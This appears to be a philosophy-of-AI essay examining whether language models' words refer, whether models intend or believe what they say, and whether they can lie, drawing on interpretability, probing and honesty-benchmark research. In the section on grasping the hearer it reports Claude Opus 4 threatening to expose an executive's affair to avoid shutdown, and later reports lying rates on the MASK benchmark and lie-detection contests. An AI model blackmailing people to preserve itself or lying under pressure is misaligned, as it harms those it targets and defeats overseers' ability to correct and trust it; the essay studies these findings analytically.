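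This account also explains Sita's use of "bat". The entry for the animal won, so she used the word for the animal and said something false. We can reach this result without mentioning her intentions. But she did intend to say *something*, like the doctor who texted a nurse instead of his child, so her slip doesn't show that words can have meaning when nobody intends anything.

Green argues for the same conclusion with Austin's phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language. Suppose someone who knows no Swahili utters "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks"), aware that it consists of a noun and a verb, and would accept that another verb could replace the second word. He has performed a phatic act, and his words have their usual meaning even though he doesn't know what they mean. If a dog is barking nearby, he has said something true. But if dust happens to settle in the shape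 of the same letters, it forms no words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Grammar does affect what language models produce, as the experiments on verbs and their subjects show. Green concludes that models perform phatic acts, so "Peano" in a chatbot's reply refers to Peano.

Green's argument has the advantage of covering every kind of word, whereas Koch's applies to names and words for kinds of things but doesn't explain how a model's "not" or "every" could have meaning. Still, sensitivity to grammar can't be enough by itself. Someone might invent a language in which "Mbwa anabweka" happens to be a well-formed sentence about the weather. She would be sensitive to its grammar when she said it, but she wouldn't be speaking Swahili. A speaker's words are Swahili because she got them, directly or indirectly, from people who speak it. Green's argument therefore needs the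 history that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, and a model's training text provides it.

Pronouns are harder, because their history doesn't determine whom they refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." They think only the speaker's intention can determine which woman "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić reply that the rules of English determine this, given how the sentences are connected. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz poked someone *because* of the tickling, but Stanley if the sentence is a list of what people did to Stanley.

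As evidence that this is a rule, they give a sentence that sounds wrong: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear the sentence as a mistake about Reagan, even though Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sentence would make perfect sense if it were about her. They still hear it that way after the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher.

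This seems convincing for the sentence about Thatcher. In the Phil and Stanley case, though, something still has to settle how the two halves are connected, and we would naturally say that a human speaker's intention settles it. So there may be ambiguous outputs that nothing resolves. But a sentence with two meanings isn't meaningless, and "Peano was an Italian mathematician" isn't ambiguous in this way.

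### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, test this view by asking where the meaning of a model's words would come from. When a biographer writes "Peano", her word refers to Peano because of what she believes and intends. The word in each printed copy of her book also refers to him, but only because it derives from what she wrote. If models are like libraries, all their words must have meaning in this derivative way.

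A word can have derivative meaning without anybody intending it. If a page falls out of the biography and blows into a faulty photocopier, "Peano" on the accidental copy still refers to Peano. But a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how a new sentence could derive its meaning from old ones. They start with a device that copies single words at random from a pile of texts. Each word keeps its meaning and reference. But if the device happened to print "Peano was born in Italy", this wouldn't be a meaningful sentence, because the words came together only by chance.

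They then imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces the name in it with another name from its texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Peano was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think a language model can similarly give new sentences a derivative meaning, because its training makes it sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

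Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful but deny that this helps language models. They ask us to imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on this community's texts would have the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive only to the statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility, not to whether text is intelligible.

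But a photocopier would also produce the same copies in both communities. If this test showed that a model's output is meaningless, it would show that photocopies are meaningless too, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. Suppose "Peano" names a volcano in the imaginary community. A photocopy made there would be about the volcano, and it is natural to say the same of a sentence from a model trained there. We should expect this if words inherit their meaning from the people who used them.

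But a name that nobody has used before can't inherit its reference, and Lederman and Mahowald think this is a serious problem for the library view. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to give a real historical figure a new name and describe him. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. It also mentioned the Committee of Public Safety, growing paranoia and an execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used that name for him.

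A librarian could easily coin a new name for Robespierre by thinking of him and choosing one. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation of GPT-4's text is similar and involves beliefs, desires and an intention to refer to Robespierre. Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best explains and predicts what it does. If they are right, coining a name is evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that it is some evidence even for people who only think that interpretationists *might* be right.

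Stone and Stojnić don't think the new name requires an intention. They imagine a friend who writes the same description but has the facts mixed up and is thinking of Paul Barras, a politician who helped to overthrow Robespierre. They claim that her text is still about Robespierre. They make a similar claim about another of Lederman and Mahowald's examples, in which a model named the things in a picture it had produced. If a friend draws a rooster and a frog and writes "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", they say, then Ted is the rooster, even if she meant it the other way round.

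The drawing example is more convincing than the Barras example. Someone could reasonably say that the friend gave a bad description of Barras, just as Lucy gave a bad description of Peano. But the name Lucy used already had a bearer, whereas only the description and whatever its inventor had in mind could determine what "Marion Starlight" refers to. People may disagree about which should count, so the case doesn't settle whether new names require intentions.

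Some new names clearly don't count against the library view. If someone asks a chatbot to write about Peano under an invented name, it might produce "Carlo Vessa published his axioms for arithmetic in 1889". "Carlo Vessa" refers to Peano here, but a find-and-replace command could have done the same. The Robespierre text is different because it has no old name to replace. A defender of the library view can still say that the new name gets its reference from old words, such as "Committee of Public Safety", which together pick out one man. Lederman and Mahowald think that such additions make the view so complicated that there is little reason to hold it. This addition seems fairly modest, but it only works for names that come with a description.

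Pepp suggests that language models may be something between a library and a librarian. People can have a particular thing in mind before they can name anything, and she thinks a model's processing might give it a basic capacity of this kind without full beliefs and intentions. Researchers could look for an internal state in GPT-4 that stood for Robespierre before the model produced its first word about "Marion Starlight". Finding one would support her suggestion.

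### Sentences that nobody meant

Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a language model's output meaningless, so they have to explain why people learn so much from it. They compare the output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. Someone who finds the trail will automatically read it as English, even if she knows how it got there. They call this kind of meaning *ersatz*, and think readers give it to a model's output by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. On their account, readers then choose whichever interpretation is likely to teach them the most.

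On this view, someone who took the chatbot's "Peano" to be the crater wouldn't have misunderstood the reply, only chosen a less useful way to read it. That is hard to believe, and the comparison with the ant is misleading, because the ant's trail has nothing to do with English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a model's false statements are false on their "most natural interpretation", but they need to explain why that interpretation is the most natural. The obvious explanation is that the model got its words from people who used them that way, which is exactly what their opponents say gives the words their meaning.

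So the chatbot's "Peano" very probably refers to Peano. This is a small achievement, because the standard for reference is so low. Stone and Stojnić say that a mindless program that stitched together passages from other texts would also meet it. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves although the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

When a bank sends out a form letter, the words are meaningful and people at the bank also mean them, because they decided what the letter should say. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot's designers don't decide the form or content of its output. The people who wrote the training text didn't mean the chatbot's sentences either, since they wrote different sentences for their own purposes. A chatbot's sentence "Peano was an Italian mathematician" can therefore be meaningful, true and about Peano without anybody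 having meant it. For the model itself to mean it, something in the model would have to work as an intention to say it.

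## Whether anything in the model works as an intention to say something

The best-known account of what it takes to mean something comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In an article of 1957, he set aside cases like "Those spots mean measles", where nobody intends anything, and asked what a speaker does when she means something by her words. In a version he published in 1969, she utters them intending three things:

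1. The hearer will respond in a certain way, for example by coming to believe something.
2. The hearer will recognise that she intends this.
3. The hearer's recognition will be part of his reason for responding that way.

When the friend types "Paris", she wants the person asking to believe that Paris is the capital of France. She wants him to see that this is why she typed it. She also expects him to believe it partly because he sees that she is trying to tell him.

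Grice defended the last two conditions with cases in which someone leads another person to believe something without telling them anything. A man leaves an enemy's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect the enemy, and his plan fails if the detective recognizes his intention. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wanting her to know that John is dead. He doesn't mind if she recognizes this intention, but she would believe John is dead from seeing the head, whatever Herod intended.

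| Case | Wants to produce a belief | Wants the hearer to see this | Wants that to be a reason for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted handkerchief | Yes | No | No |
| Herod and Salome | Yes | Yes | No |
| The friend's "Paris" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A student who answers "1815" in an exam isn't trying to inform the examiner, who already knows when the Battle of Waterloo took place. Grice adjusted his account for such cases by allowing that a speaker may intend only to make the hearer think that she believes what she says. A chatbot is often in the student's position, because people like to test it with questions they can answer themselves.

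If a model means something by "Paris", we should expect three things. First, something in the network should determine what the model is going to say before the words appear. Second, the network should represent the hearer in some way, since the intention is about what he will believe and recognise. Third, the model should be able to distinguish words it intended from slips and from words someone else attributed to it, much as a speaker normally can because she utters her words with an intention.

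### A rhyme chosen in advance

Although a language model produces one token at a time, it can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. In March 2025 the Anthropic team that traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line.

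The researchers then suppressed these features one at a time. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Haiku ended the line with "jaguar" when they suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", and with "habit" when they suppressed only the "rabbit" feature. In the second case, the words before the rhyme changed too, and the hunger in the line became "a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit".

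They also planted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed some features, or Haiku may not always plan.

A forecast can also represent a word in advance, but a forecaster who learns that she was wrong changes the forecast, whereas an intention makes things happen to fit it. By this standard, Haiku's representation of "rabbit" is more like an intention, because when researchers swapped the word, the line changed to fit the new one.

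Haiku is a proprietary model, so outsiders have had to look for planning in open ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal state must cause the model to produce the planned word later, and the same state must cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas". But it would produce "is" whatever the capital was, so representing Austin early doesn't count as planning.

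Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters for signs of planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to produce "an" because the noun will be "accountant". The largest model got over 80% of such cases right, while the smallest ones always produced "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the models were using those features to choose the article. The evidence of planning was weaker in rhyming couplets. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

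Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more positive in *What's the plan?*, finding signs of preparation in all 23 open models they tested. They deleted the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. If the earlier words prepare for a rhyme in "-ight", words like "light" should come up more often than chance, and they did. In one couplet, Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it produced "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

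The disagreement may come partly from differences in method. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they tested how well the words suited the rhyme. The steering may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a small effect. Maar and colleagues' test can detect smaller effects, but doing better than chance is a low standard for planning.

In most open models, steering works only when applied to the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. A model that did not plan ahead, and used "wing" only when it needed a rhyme, would respond in much the same way. The line break is a better place to look for a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in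 Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although a probe could read the coming rhyme from activity at the same place.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four smaller models. Replacing the activity there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. When a word was planted at the line break, it came out at the beginning of the line instead of the end in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where Anthropic's finding holds, not as a refutation of it.

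So some models plan some rhymes. This answers the objection that a system producing one token at a time can't aim beyond the next one. But the plan is only about a word, and Haiku could plan to end a line on "rabbit" without representing anyone who might read the poem.

### A grasp of the hearer

Tiehen thinks that language models can't represent a hearer's mind at all. His argument has four steps:

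1. Nothing can learn about causes from statistics alone unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Language models learn from statistics alone and start with no such assumptions, so they don't understand causation.
3. To understand beliefs and intentions is to have a theory of what causes them and what they cause, so language models don't understand beliefs or intentions.
4. Speech acts require an intention about what a hearer will believe and recognise, so language models can't perform them.

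The claim about statistics comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, which cover the years 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely explanation is that droughts made people pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation:

P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

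Here "do(prayer)" means that someone makes the prayer happen rather than just observing it. The correlation alone fits both this explanation and the hypothesis that prayer brings rain.

Tiehen argues that models can't have intentions about beliefs. He doesn't deny that they have other intentions, and he would even accept "objectives" in place of "intentions". He imagines a church chatbot that produces "Please God, make it rain" whenever users mention a drought. He thinks the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anybody might understand the words and act on them. He admits that his argument may fail if asserting something requires only expressing a belief, not intending to give someone else that belief.

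The second step is the weakest. Training text includes repair manuals, reports of experiments and explanations of why praying doesn't bring rain, so it isn't much like a table of rainfall and prayers. People also learn about most causes from what others tell them. Tiehen could reply that people understand these explanations only because they already know from their own actions what causing something is. But assistants also learn from their own replies. In reinforcement learning, part of post-training, the model produces a reply, and the training process adjusts the weights according to how well the reply scores. This is closer to doing something and seeing what happens than to reading old records. It doesn't prove that models understand causes, but Pearl's point about passive statistics no longer rules it out.

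Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states and use them to predict behaviour. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, one has to recognise that she falsely believes the marble is still in the basket. GPT-4 passed a version in which someone moves a file between shared folders. In a study by Street and colleagues, GPT-4 also correctly answered 93% of questions with six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want ..."), compared with 82% for people.

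Tiehen suggests that models do this differently from people. Nobody can see a pain or a belief, so a child has to infer them as hidden causes of what people do. But the *words* "pain" and "belief" are as visible in a text as "crying", and a model can learn which words go together without any theory of what they stand for.

We can check this by looking inside a network. In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks, and asked what each character believed was in them. The network attached internal tags to the characters, containers and drinks, and used the tags to look up the answer. If the story added that one character could see the other, another tag linked the observed character's actions to the observer's beliefs. When the researchers swapped tags, the answers changed as predicted. The network therefore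 kept track of who had seen what, and didn't rely only on which words tend to occur near "believes". But the stories were very simple, and keeping such a record doesn't require knowing how beliefs affect what people do, so Tiehen could accept the result and still deny that the model has a theory of mind.

He also argues that if models understood minds, they would constantly use that understanding to get what they want, by lying, pleading and making threats. He isn't impressed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail him, because the chatbot didn't follow through and had no clear goal. But he would find it far more convincing than any test score if models regularly seemed to lie or threaten blackmail to achieve their goals.

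Anthropic published evidence of this kind in June 2025. Its researchers let models handle email in an invented company. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. A threat is a good test of Grice's analysis because, unlike a planted handkerchief, it works only if the victim recognises the intention behind it. However, the researchers had designed the situation to leave few alternatives, and blackmail is common in fiction, so the model may have been continuing a familiar plot. Still, its threat suited this executive and served a goal in the story, which is what Tiehen said the Bing case lacked.

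His requirement may also be too strict for people. Most children fail the test with Sally's marble until they are about four, but three-year-olds often tell people things. Either they understand more about beliefs than the test reveals, or telling someone something requires less than Tiehen thinks. A defender of language models could use either answer.

### Whose word was "bread"?

Developers can write the start of an assistant's reply and let the model continue it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this to test whether a model can tell its own words from someone else's. He put the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and in its next turn the model described the word as an accident. He then repeated the experiment, but added a pattern of activity that represents bread to the network's activity at a point before the planted word.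 This time the model accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say. Lindsey is an Anthropic researcher and tested Anthropic's models, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.

This is possible because attention lets the network use the numbers it computed for earlier tokens. When someone asks about "bread", the network can compare the word with the activity before it. If the same thing happens in ordinary use, a model that answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris" because of an unlucky draw could have some basis for treating "Lyon" as a slip, since the activity before the draw favoured "Paris".

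The text alone can't explain why the model's verdict changed, because it was the same in both versions of the experiment, and any reader could tell that "bread" was out of place in both. The planted activity may simply have made "bread" less surprising, which is harder to rule out. The model would then be checking whether the word fits what came before, without remembering an intention. People may sometimes do something similar. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

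In a related experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in the model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires trials with no planted concept, since a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every one. Macar, Yang and colleagues reported moderate detection rates and no false alarms in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Detection was best when the model was acting as a post-trained assistant, so they think the ability comes largely from post-training. Lindsey warns that models may make up the other details they give about their experience.

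In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models often detected that something was unusual but could not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed less text to detect a concept than to name it correctly.

Better instructions help with both tasks. Giving one open model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.2%, with hardly any more false alarms. With this information, the model's guesses among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the right answer, up from 0.62. Perfect guesses would carry about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common. The model therefore had some access to the content, but not much.

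*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different objection. It accepts that detection is accurate but questions what detection consists in. A model might represent its own state, or it might just react to an irregularity and report it, just as a driver can notice that her car feels wrong without knowing what is happening in the engine.

Training can make detection much more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen model to detect 95.5% of planted concepts with no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a much smaller model that learned to name concepts it hadn't met in training, such as "volcano". But training may teach a network only to detect planted activity. These results would be more relevant to Grice if the training also made the models better at recognising words that someone else had put into their replies.

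### Speech that nothing triggers

An older objection to the idea that a machine could mean what it says starts from Descartes's doubt that a machine could reply sensibly. Noam Chomsky broadened this doubt into the claim that people can say indefinitely many things, that their surroundings don't determine which they say, and that what they say still fits the situation.

Chomsky had already used the point in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who treated speech as a response under the control of stimuli. Someone who looks at a painting may say "Dutch", but she may also say that it clashes with the wallpaper, hangs too low, or reminds her of a camping trip. We can always afterwards name some feature of the situation as the stimulus, but we couldn't have predicted the remark from the painting.

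In *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, Carchidi complains that Millière and Buckner begin with Descartes and then neglect this tradition. The complaint is fair, because a machine that always gave appropriate answers would meet only part of Chomsky's description. It would still lack the freedom he describes if its answers were triggered responses.

An ordinary chatbot seems to lack an intention to say something. It produces nothing until someone sends a message, and then it has to produce something, even if only the marker that ends the reply. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same text will in principle get the same reply. Random draws make the replies vary, but they don't make them free, just as rolling dice to choose words wouldn't make a person's speech free.

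But Chomsky denied only that a speaker's surroundings control what she says. He left room for causes inside her. For a chatbot, the latest message is part of the surroundings, while the trained weights are inside the model. The question "What do you think of it?" can lead to very different replies depending on the earlier conversation and on which model receives it. That is already quite far from the sort of response Skinner had in mind.

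An agent that runs for days is a harder case. While working on something else, it might find a fault that nobody asked about and either warn the person responsible or decide that the fault is too small to mention. Such a warning fits the situation, though no message from that person triggered it. A person's instructions started the whole process, but that is also true of an employee who reports a fault a week after her manager assigned her a task. So an agent can meet Chomsky's description, at least in its behaviour.

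This makes it more natural to credit the agent with the warning, but it doesn't settle whether the agent means anything by it. A smoke alarm that ran random checks could also go off at the right moment without being prompted. We would still need to know whether something in the agent represents the recipient, and whether that representation affects what the agent writes.

### From a planned word to an intention to be understood

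Suppose someone tells a chatbot he is going to Lyon to see the French parliament, and it replies, "The parliament is in Paris, not Lyon". A friend would add "not Lyon" because she realised he was mistaken. Researchers could look for a state in the network that represents his mistake before the reply begins, change only that state, and see whether "not Lyon" disappears. They would also need a version in which he mentions Lyon without being mistaken, to make sure the network isn't just reacting to the word. A positive result would show that the model's representation of what he believes helps determine its reply.

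That still wouldn't distinguish telling him from planting a handkerchief. An agent could correct him openly, or it could leave a map of Paris where he is bound to find it. If the open correction counts as telling in Grice's sense, a state that represents him as recognising the agent's aim should be active when the agent corrects him, but not when it leaves the map. The blackmail experiment involved an open threat, but it studied behaviour, so we don't know whether the network had any such state.

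The friend didn't go through Grice's conditions one by one when she typed "Paris", so it would be unfair to demand that of the model. Her intention shows in what she is ready to do. If he took "Paris" for the name of a band she was listening to, she would explain that she was answering his question. Chatbots also clear up misunderstandings, so on this undemanding reading they come closer to satisfying Grice's analysis. But here too we need to look inside the network, because Haiku's false account of how it did addition shows that a model's description of its own workings may be wrong.

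There is good evidence that some models aim at particular words, and some evidence that models keep track of what people believe. To have the intention Grice described, a model would have to combine the two, choosing its words *because* of what it expects the hearer to believe and recognise. None of these experiments has shown that happening inside a network.

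## Whether beliefs stand behind the statements

The friend who typed "Paris" believed that Paris is the capital of France. If she had thought it was Lyon and typed "Paris" to mislead the person asking, she would have lied, even though her answer was true. A sincere statement expresses something the speaker believes and a lie contradicts that belief, so a system without beliefs can neither lie nor be sincere. It can still give a wrong answer without lying, as the adder with the broken wire does when it shows 31 for 36 + 59.

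People call chatbots liars, and some researchers measure how often chatbots lie. These measurements make sense only if models have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief.

### Two theories of belief

Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, attribute beliefs and desires to a system together, if doing so best explains what it does. If a woman runs for a train, we explain it by saying that she wants to catch the train and believes she is late. To find out whether a model has beliefs, an interpretationist would check whether one set of beliefs and goals explains what it does across many situations. A calculator doesn't qualify, because anyone who knows that it adds can predict what it will show without assuming that it has beliefs.

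Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Dretske, hold that a system believes something only if it has an inner state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They would want evidence from probing and intervening on the system's inner states. The two theories can conflict. Blockhead's replies would be easy to explain by attributing beliefs to it, but it contains only a lookup table. A network could also have an orderly inner record of facts and still behave too erratically for anyone to say what it was trying to do.

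Goldstein and Levinstein's 2026 article *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* applies both theories to language models. Cappelen and Dever would reject this approach, which they call the Reverse, and they also deny that studying a network's mechanisms can reveal its mental states. But an observer can't easily tell a lie from an honest mistake from a model's reply, so it seems worth considering other evidence too.

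### What a model represents

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. An inner state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and exist because some process selected it.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave it the rules or described the board. The researchers could nevertheless use probes to tell from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activity to change a square, the predicted moves changed too. When they left one of Othello's four possible opening moves out of the training,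 the network did equally well on games that began with it.

This is strong evidence that the network kept track of the board. Larger models seem to keep track of facts about the world as well. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2 models, which had learned about both only from text.

Goldstein and Levinstein use such results against three common sceptical challenges. They reply to the grounding problem that cats cause people to write about cats, so a long causal chain connects cats to the network. They add that a barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both. They answer the claim that models only predict words by saying that representing the world may help them do so. They counter the claim that models only memorise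 by citing a small network that memorised sums early in training, then learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers.

These replies work well against the claim that models represent nothing, but a barometer can represent a coming storm without believing that one is coming. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representation isn't enough for belief, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. They also acknowledge evidence that Othello-GPT computes its moves from the board using thousands of one-off rules rather than a few principles.

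### One fact and four requirements

To believe that Paris is the capital of France is to take that claim to be true, not just to have information about Paris. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. They set four requirements for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

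| Requirement | What it demands | Test with "Paris is the capital of France" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled facts | It marks this sentence as true and "Lyon is the capital of France" as false |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | It marks "Paris is not the capital of France" as false and "France's capital is Paris" as true |
| Uniformity | It works the same way for all subjects | The same pattern of activity marks "75 is bigger than 50" as true |
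| Use | The model relies on it | If researchers switch the mark to "false", the model stops sending people to Paris when they ask the way to the French capital |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, because beliefs should help explain why models do so well, and only true ones would. They apply the requirement only to questions a model ought to get right, much as someone interpreting an unknown language starts with remarks about the weather rather than monetary policy.

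Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four requirements. If a woman's brain stored facts about cities quite differently from facts about numbers, we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about either. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because researchers need it to read a model's beliefs about new subjects. They allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense.

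Use is the hardest to test. In one of their examples, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should choose the newspaper. But this prediction assumes that the model is trying to give good advice. A model trying to deceive people would also need to know what keeps them dry, but would use that knowledge differently.

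### Probes for truth

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could detect from a model's activity whether a sentence was true. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none with "not". Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. So the probes passed the accuracy test on the original sentences but failed the coherence test. They may have learned to detect whether the words in a sentence are associated, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" are with or without a "not".

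Collin Burns and colleagues had instead trained their probe to give a sentence and its negation coherent probabilities, without labelling the sentences as true or false. This method also proved fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute this to the many properties besides truth that behave in the same way, such as being what most Westerners believe.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether models use the internal activity that seems to encode truth. They asked models whether statements were true or false, altered that activity, and reported that this could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Representationalists hope for this kind of result. However, the pattern for truth seemed to differ between sentences that say where a city is and sentences that say where it isn't, which is some evidence against uniformity. The task was also narrow, because a belief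 about Paris should affect travel advice as well as true-or-false answers.

More recent results suggest that unfamiliar cases are still a problem. In July 2026 the research group EleutherAI took part in a contest to detect lies by versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. Its researchers tested five linear probes, and each rated lies as significantly more honest than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar set of examples. Results also varied between models. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, one of the organisers' probes scored 0.950 for Qwen and 0.475 for Nemotron on the same set.

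EleutherAI's best method without access to the models' internal activity averaged 0.926. In this method, a smaller model answered each question itself and then judged whether the tested model's claims were false or misleading. Adding information from inside the tested model raised the average only to 0.945, so most of the success came from checking facts. EleutherAI wonders how far this counts as lie detection. Fact-checking can show that a reply is false without showing anything about what the model believes.

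### What models say under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure lying by comparing a model's answers with one another. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to say something else. For example, they might ask it neutrally whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They asked each question three times, and for yes-or-no questions they added two related ones. If the answers were all consistent, they counted this as a belief. They also gave the model a prompt that gave it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a statement that the truth would undermine. If the model then contradicted its answer to the neutral question, they counted that as a lie.

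*The MASK Benchmark* tested 30 models on 1,500 such scenarios. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power answered the neutral questions more accurately (a correlation of 0.87), but they weren't more honest (−0.60). In a post about the study with the same title, however, the researchers say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

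Unlike a test of factual knowledge, the design can distinguish a model that contradicts itself from one that doesn't know the answer. A model that gives the right poverty rate when asked neutrally and a wrong one in a press statement hasn't simply failed to learn the figure. But Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie also requires an intention to make someone accept the falsehood. They built that intention into the scenarios without checking whether the models had it.

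The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply and asked about what it had said. Its admissions agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o could have reread the conversation and noticed that the statement was false, as could anyone who knew the poverty rate.

Later models have done much better. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking, scores models by the percentage of 500 private scenarios in which they don't lie. Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode scored 95.3, compared with 72.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, 60.1 for GPT-4o and 44.5 for a version of DeepSeek V3 from March 2025.

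A high score doesn't show that a model has beliefs and expresses them, though. The ranking counts a reply as not lying if it is evasive or if the model's answers to the neutral questions are inconsistent. Scale Labs puts such replies at about 25–35% of the total. A machine that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, and both related answers would fit in a quarter of those. It would therefore have a "belief" on one question in 16 and contradict it half the time, so it would score about 97.

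### The same question in other words

The coin-tossing machine has no beliefs because nothing stays fixed from one answer to the next. Real models are far more consistent, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often, which they take as evidence that models have beliefs. It is some evidence, but a person can repeat a memorised sentence perfectly without believing it, so rewording the question is a better test than repeating it.

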